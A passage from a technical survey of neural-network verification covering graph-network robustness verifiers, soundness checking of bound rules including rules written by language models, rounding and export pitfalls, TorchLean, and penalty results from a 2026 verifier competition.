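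On cases with up to ten deletions that every version of the program could solve, Roblight averaged 0.002 seconds on Cora with sum aggregation, compared with 5.1 seconds without any of these improvements. With m fragile edges, the number of steps was typically about 2 to the power 0.29(m + 1). For 20 edges this is around 70 steps, while a full search could take two million. Budget-aware bounds hardly reduced the number of steps. They matter more when a solver uses one relaxation to cover many graphs than when a search can split those graphs into smaller sets.

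The main comparison used networks with four rounds and 32 hidden features per node, one more round than in the GNNev experiments. Lu and colleagues tested every paper with up to 1, 2, 5 and 10 deletions, against all other labels, with a limit of five minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per case:

| Dataset | Aggregation | Cases | Roblight | Average time | GNNev | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
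| Cora | sum | 10,832 | 10,826 | 0.22 s | 8,122 | 23.3 s |
| Cora | maximum | 10,832 | 10,813 | 0.36 s | 7,092 | 93.6 s |
| Cora | mean | 10,832 | 10,832 | 0.11 s | 7,473 | 24.0 s |
| CiteSeer | sum | 13,248 | 13,228 | 0.13 s | 12,367 | 15.2 s |
| CiteSeer | maximum | 13,248 | 13,206 | 0.26 s | 11,020 | 71.4 s |
| CiteSeer | mean | 13,248 | 13,234 | 0.09 s | 11,708 | 13.9 s |

The averages cover only the cases that each program solved, so they understate the difference. On MUTAG, where the attacker could add and delete edges, Roblight decided all 1,128 cases in an average of 0.14 seconds, while Hojny and colleagues' program decided 478 within ten minutes each. In a later version of their paper, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Roblight is faster than GNNev but point out that Roblight cannot handle uncertain features.

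Roblight can also compute how many deletions a prediction survives. For the Cora network with sum aggregation, 1,447 of the 2,708 papers keep their label whichever citations the attacker deletes, while 580 change their label after a single well-chosen deletion. Roblight left only 17 papers undecided after ten minutes each.

No exact method can be fast in every case unless P = NP. Lu and colleagues show this with a target node that has n neighbours with positive whole numbers as features and one more neighbour with the feature −t. The attacker may delete all but one of the edges. A small fixed network can compute the absolute value of the sum of the remaining features and change its answer only if the result is 0. The attacker then succeeds exactly when some of the n numbers add up to t, and deciding whether any do is NP-complete. Lu and colleagues know of no tool that gives exact results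 for networks with more than four rounds and 32 hidden features per node.

### Graphs of any size

All of these methods start from a given graph, so there are finitely many graphs to check and the question is always decidable. Other claims cover every possible input graph, for example that a network never labels a molecule toxic if it lacks a certain group of atoms. *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks*, by Sälzer and Lange, proves that verifying such claims is undecidable in general for networks that classify whole graphs.

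According to Liu and colleagues, Sälzer and Lange also prove that robustness is decidable for networks that classify single nodes, if no node has more than a fixed number of neighbours. Only a limited number of nodes can then influence a prediction, however large the graph is, and those nodes can be connected in only finitely many ways. This argument does not apply to networks that classify whole graphs, because they add up the features of all nodes at the end.

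Restricting the arithmetic also helps. Liu and colleagues cite two 2024 papers showing that certain questions about all input graphs are then PSPACE-complete, so an algorithm can answer them with polynomial memory but may need exponential time. These results require yes-or-no features, whole-number or fractional weights, and a truncated ReLU, which limits values to between 0 and 1. They do not cover the networks that GNNev and Roblight verify, which have real-valued features and an ordinary ReLU.

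## Checking the rules and the code that applies them

The composition proof assumes that every rule is sound, and it applies only to the graph that the verifier analyses. A wrong rule, a graph that differs from the network that runs, or rounding errors can therefore lead a verifier to report a false proof. These faults are easy to miss because bounds that are too narrow look precise and lead to more proofs.

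### A wrong rule for one operation

HardSigmoid is a substitute for the sigmoid that takes less computation. It returns 0 below −3, 1 above 3, and x/6 + ½ in between. Gu and colleagues show a faulty rule that the language model Llama 4 Maverick wrote for HardSigmoid. When the input range [l, u] extends beyond both −3 and 3, the rule uses the chord from (l, 0) to (u, 1) as both the lower and the upper bound.

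On [−4, 4] this chord is x/8 + ½. At x = 3 the function returns 1, but the upper line is at 0.875. At x = −3 the function returns 0, but the lower line is at 0.125. A test at −4, 0 and 4 would miss the error, because the chord is exact at all three points. Using two separate lines fixes the rule. The line through (−4, 0) and (3, 1) stays above the function, and the line through (−3, 0) and (4, 1) stays below it.

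Handwritten rules sometimes contain errors too. *ConstraintFlow* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2024) notes that people often report subtle bugs in the main verification libraries. Proving these libraries correct is impractical because they contain thousands of lines of general-purpose code that mix the mathematics with optimisations.

### ConstraintFlow: proving a rule sound automatically

ConstraintFlow is a small programming language in which the rules are short enough to check by machine. The user writes what the analysis stores for each neuron, the condition those stored items express, a rule for each operation, and the order for visiting the graph. DeepPoly takes 13 lines in total, and its condition is that the neuron's value lies within both its numerical range and its two linear bounds.

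The checker turns the soundness condition into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. For the upper line of an unstable ReLU, the question is whether there are numbers with

l ≤ x ≤ u, l < 0 < u and ReLU(x) > u(x − l)/(u − l).

If no x between l and u puts ReLU above the line, whatever the values of l and u, the line is a sound upper bound for every input range. Suppose the programmer forgets the constant term and writes ux/(u − l). The solver can then return the counterexample l = −1, u = 1 and x = 1, where ReLU gives 1 but the faulty line gives ½.

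Back-substitution is harder to check because the number of steps depends on the network. The programmer supplies an invariant, similar to the invariants used for recurrent networks. For a lower bound on a neuron n, the invariant is that the current expression e never exceeds n. If one replacement step preserves e ≤ n, then any number of steps preserves it.

The checker also uses a symbolic network instead of a particular trained one, so the result holds for any architecture up to a size limit. Singh and colleagues used it to verify current methods within a few minutes, and they report that it also finds subtle bugs in unsound methods.

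ProveSound, the successor to this checker, either proves a rule sound for all descriptions in the domain or returns a counterexample. A separate compiler turns the rules into executable programs. The proof applies to the rule as the user wrote it, with real numbers, so it doesn't cover compiler bugs or rounding errors. The underlying solver, Z3, also can't directly handle functions that involve exponentials, such as the sigmoid.

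### Letting a language model write the rule

In November 2025, Gu and colleagues combined ProveSound with language models to produce new rules automatically:

1. The model receives a description of the operation and the domain, the grammar of ConstraintFlow and two example rules. It writes several candidates.
2. A program looks for syntax and type errors, and a second model tries to repair them.
3. ProveSound checks each valid candidate. If one is sound, the search ends.
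4. Otherwise, the program calculates how far each candidate is from being sound. The best one and its counterexamples go into the next prompt.

Step 4 calculates the cost by sampling points in the input ranges where the rule fails and measuring how far the function's value lies outside the bounds, giving more weight to points where the function is steep. For the faulty HardSigmoid rule, the solver's counterexamples included the ranges [−4, 4], [−5, 4] and [−5, 5], and the highest cost among these three was 0.023.

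A new candidate replaces the old one only if it lowers the cost by more than 0.0001, so a cost that starts at 0.023 can improve at most 230 times before it reaches 0. Gu and colleagues present this argument as a proof of convergence, but it assumes that the model always finds another improvement, and in practice the search can run out of attempts.

GPT-5 wrote a sound HardSigmoid rule without needing any counterexamples. GPT-4o needed several rounds, and Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4 needed many more. No sound DeepPoly rule for HardSigmoid had existed before.

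Gu and colleagues then used GPT-5's rules to verify image classifiers. For operations that already had a handwritten rule, they verified the same share of correctly classified images with either rule, for example 95% on one network with HardTanh and 84.6% on another. For operations without a handwritten rule, the share ranged from 11.5% on a HardSwish network to 100% on HardSigmoid networks. The low figures could be due to imprecise rules or to networks that are not robust, and there is no other rule to compare with.

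GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in Transformers, was the hardest test. ProveSound can't check its rule, so Gu and colleagues checked it by hand. Their published description wrongly gives the output range as the values of GELU at the two ends of the input range, which would be correct only if GELU always rose. GELU falls to about −0.17 near x = −0.75 before it rises. On [−2, 0], the end values are about −0.05 and 0, so the stated range leaves out −0.17. The linear bounds in the same rule are sound. If the program used the range as printed, its proof rates of 94–100% on GELU networks are unreliable.

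### The graph analysed and the graph that runs

Even if every rule is correct, a verifier's proof may not hold for the deployed network if the verifier analysed a different one. Most users define their network in PyTorch and export it to ONNX, a file format for computation graphs that verifiers can read. *TorchLean* describes several ways the export can change the network. Some exporters run the network once and record the operations, so they miss any branch that this run did not take. Suppose a program returns x if x is positive and −x otherwise. An export recorded at x = 2 contains only the first branch. For inputs in [−2, −1], a verifier would prove that the output is negative, while the original program returns a positive number.

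Other errors leave the shapes of all arrays intact, so the program doesn't crash. For example, a batch might hold two inputs with two scores each, and a bias vector (1, 0) should add 1 to the first score of each input. If the program applies the vector along the wrong axis, it adds 1 to both scores of the first input. If that input's scores are (0.5, 1), they should become (1.5, 1), which selects the first label, but they become (1.5, 2), which selects the second.

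### Rounding

Most verification methods assume real numbers, but computers round the results of their calculations. The usual 32-bit floating-point format has 24 significant binary digits, so just above 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 it can represent only every second whole number. Suppose a network computes z = x + 2²⁴ and then y = z − 2²⁴. With real numbers, y equals x, but for x = 1 the computer rounds 16,777,217 to 16,777,216 and returns y = 0.

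The verifier's own calculations round as well. The remedy is outward rounding, in which the program rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. GPUPoly, the graphics-processor verifier by Müller and colleagues, does this during back-substitution by storing each coefficient as an interval. Multiplying the interval [a, b] by a positive weight w gives

[aw rounded down, bw rounded up],

and a negative weight swaps the two ends. Additions follow the same pattern.

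Each coefficient then takes two numbers instead of one, and each multiplication or addition becomes two. A matrix of 1,000 × 1,000 coefficients grows from 4 to 8 megabytes, and full back-substitution for ten layers of 1,000 units takes about 10¹¹ operations. Memory and the number of operations still grow with the size of the network at the same rate as before.

Rounding the verifier's results outward covers only the verifier's own rounding errors, so the analysis must also add the largest possible rounding error of each network operation. In the example, back-substitution simplifies y = x + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ to y = x without any rounding. It therefore proves that y = 1 when x = 1, although the computer returns 0. Rounding can change z = x + 2²⁴ by at most 1, and including this error gives the correct enclosure [0, 2] for y. The rounding error also depends on the order of additions, which graphics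 processors may change from one run to the next.

Attackers can exploit such gaps. *TorchLean* cites 2020 work by Jia and Rinard, who used numerical errors to refute robustness claims that verifiers had proved. LeCates and Wu state that Luna's guarantees hold only if rounding errors are ignored, and that other state-of-the-art tools also compute their bounds in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. PyRAT is a partial exception, as its developers say it accounts for rounding when it runs on a CPU.

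### TorchLean: one graph for running and proving

TorchLean, released in February 2026, addresses the conversion problem by using the same graph for everything. Users define a network in Lean in a style similar to PyTorch. Each node in the resulting graph has an operation label and a fixed output shape, and each operation has a mathematical definition in Lean. The same graph can run with real numbers, floating-point numbers, intervals or linear bounds. Because array shapes are part of the types, Lean rejects many shape mismatches before the program runs.

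How much Lean guarantees differs from part to part:

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Translation of a network into the graph | Proved for a limited class of programs |
| Interval and linear bounds | Proved for a selected set of operations |
| Calculation of gradients | Proved for graphs whose operations have correct derivative rules |
| Model of 32-bit arithmetic | Proved to match rounded real arithmetic, barring overflow and special values |
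| Certificates from outside verifiers | Checked by a program written in Lean |
| Graphics-processor code and actual hardware | Assumed to match the model |

The strongest result on bound propagation is TorchLean's proof that propagating boxes is sound for the supported operations. TorchLean also implements forward and backward linear bounds, but α,β-CROWN-style slope optimisation and branch-and-bound are not yet fully available inside Lean.

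Outside programs can supply the tighter bounds. A certificate from such a program lists the boxes, linear bounds, ReLU slopes and any assumptions about which units are active. The checker recomputes each step and rejects the certificate if anything does not match. If the checker is correct, bugs in the outside program cannot cause a false proof.

On 30 robustness properties of networks for handwritten digits, the methods compared as follows:

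| Where the bounds came from | Method | Proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | Boxes | 0 | 6.1 s |
| Lean | Linear bounds | 6 | 22.6 s |
| Lean | Linear bounds, optimised slopes | 6 | 14.2 s |
| Outside program, CPU | Optimised slopes | 13 | 8.4 s |
| Outside program, GPU | Optimised slopes | 13 | 7.7 s |

*TorchLean* labels the first three rows "Lean-verified", which is easy to misread. The programs in these tests use Lean's fast built-in floating-point numbers, and Lean's proof checker cannot check claims about those numbers without extra assumptions. The six successes therefore come from running a Lean program with arithmetic that is assumed to be correct.

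The alternative is TorchLean's own bit-by-bit model of 32-bit arithmetic, for which it proves that the interval operations enclose the true values. One stage of training a neural controller took about 1,212 seconds with this model, roughly 80,000 times as long as the 0.015 seconds it took in PyTorch.

### Hidden counterexamples

Most users run a verifier whose code nobody has proved correct, so testing matters. The verifier ACT, for example, can run the network on sample inputs and check that every intermediate value lies within the computed bounds. This check would expose the faulty HardSigmoid rule as soon as a sample reached x = 3, but it can miss errors that affect only a few inputs.

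Ordinary benchmarks are a weak test of soundness because a false proof goes unnoticed if no tool finds a counterexample. SoundnessBench, by the α,β-CROWN team, has properties for which the designers planted counterexamples, which they chose so that the usual gradient-based searches would have trouble finding them. If a verifier reports a proof for one of these properties, the proof is certainly false.

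The 2026 competition on which Ladner and colleagues report used a version with 60 properties of a feed-forward and a residual network. A correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one cost 150:

| Tool | Proved | Counterexamples | Penalties | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 | 530 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 | 440 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 | 210 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 | 140 |
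| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 | 140 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 | 110 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 | −930 |

CORA found none of the planted counterexamples but received no penalties, so it left those properties undecided, as a sound tool should. α,β-CROWN answered six more properties correctly than Vibecheck but finished behind it because of one penalty.

The SAT ReLU benchmark also has known answers. Its designer generated 100 logical formulas, half of which have a solution, and encoded each as a small ReLU network. SuperSimple received 14 penalties on this benchmark and CORA received one.

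### When a counterexample counts

If two tools disagree, the competition accepts a claimed violation only if the tool supplies a valid counterexample. Earlier competitions allowed small numerical deviations from the constraints, so both tools could be right. Suppose a network returns y = x, the input range is [0, 1] and the property is y ≤ 1. The property is true, but with a tolerance of 0.0001, x = 1.00005 counts as a permitted input and violates it.

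Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing ONNX files, and ignore any output the tool reported. If the output from ONNX Runtime also violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid, and any tool that reported a proof gets a penalty. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets full points, but the result cannot be used to penalise other tools.

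The rule keeps tolerances from enlarging the input region, but it does not settle every borderline case. The reference program also rounds, so its output can differ from the real-number result that most verifiers analyze. Using a fixed software version makes the decision repeatable but not mathematically exact.

### Incorrect results in 2026

Eight of the 13 tools had at least one penalty in the regular track:

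| Tool | Penalties |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

These figures include missing and invalid counterexamples, so they are not counts of false proofs. Agate's developer attributes some of its penalties to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT received 86 of its 94 penalties on one benchmark of sentence classifiers, where nnenum had 54. Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, n2v and Bright had no penalties.

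A low penalty count is not strong evidence that a verifier is sound. SobolBox estimates the output range by sampling and optimisation, and reports a proof if the estimated range contains no violation. Its developer describes such proofs as unsound because the true range may be wider. The competition still credited it with 204 proofs and gave it only two penalties.

The image Transformer benchmark may also fail to reveal unsound verifiers, as its designers warn, because they removed most properties with known counterexamples. ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and Vibecheck 111. On the residual networks for CIFAR-100, ACT proved only 35 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 127. ACT's 200 proofs may still all be correct, since no tool found a counterexample to any of them.
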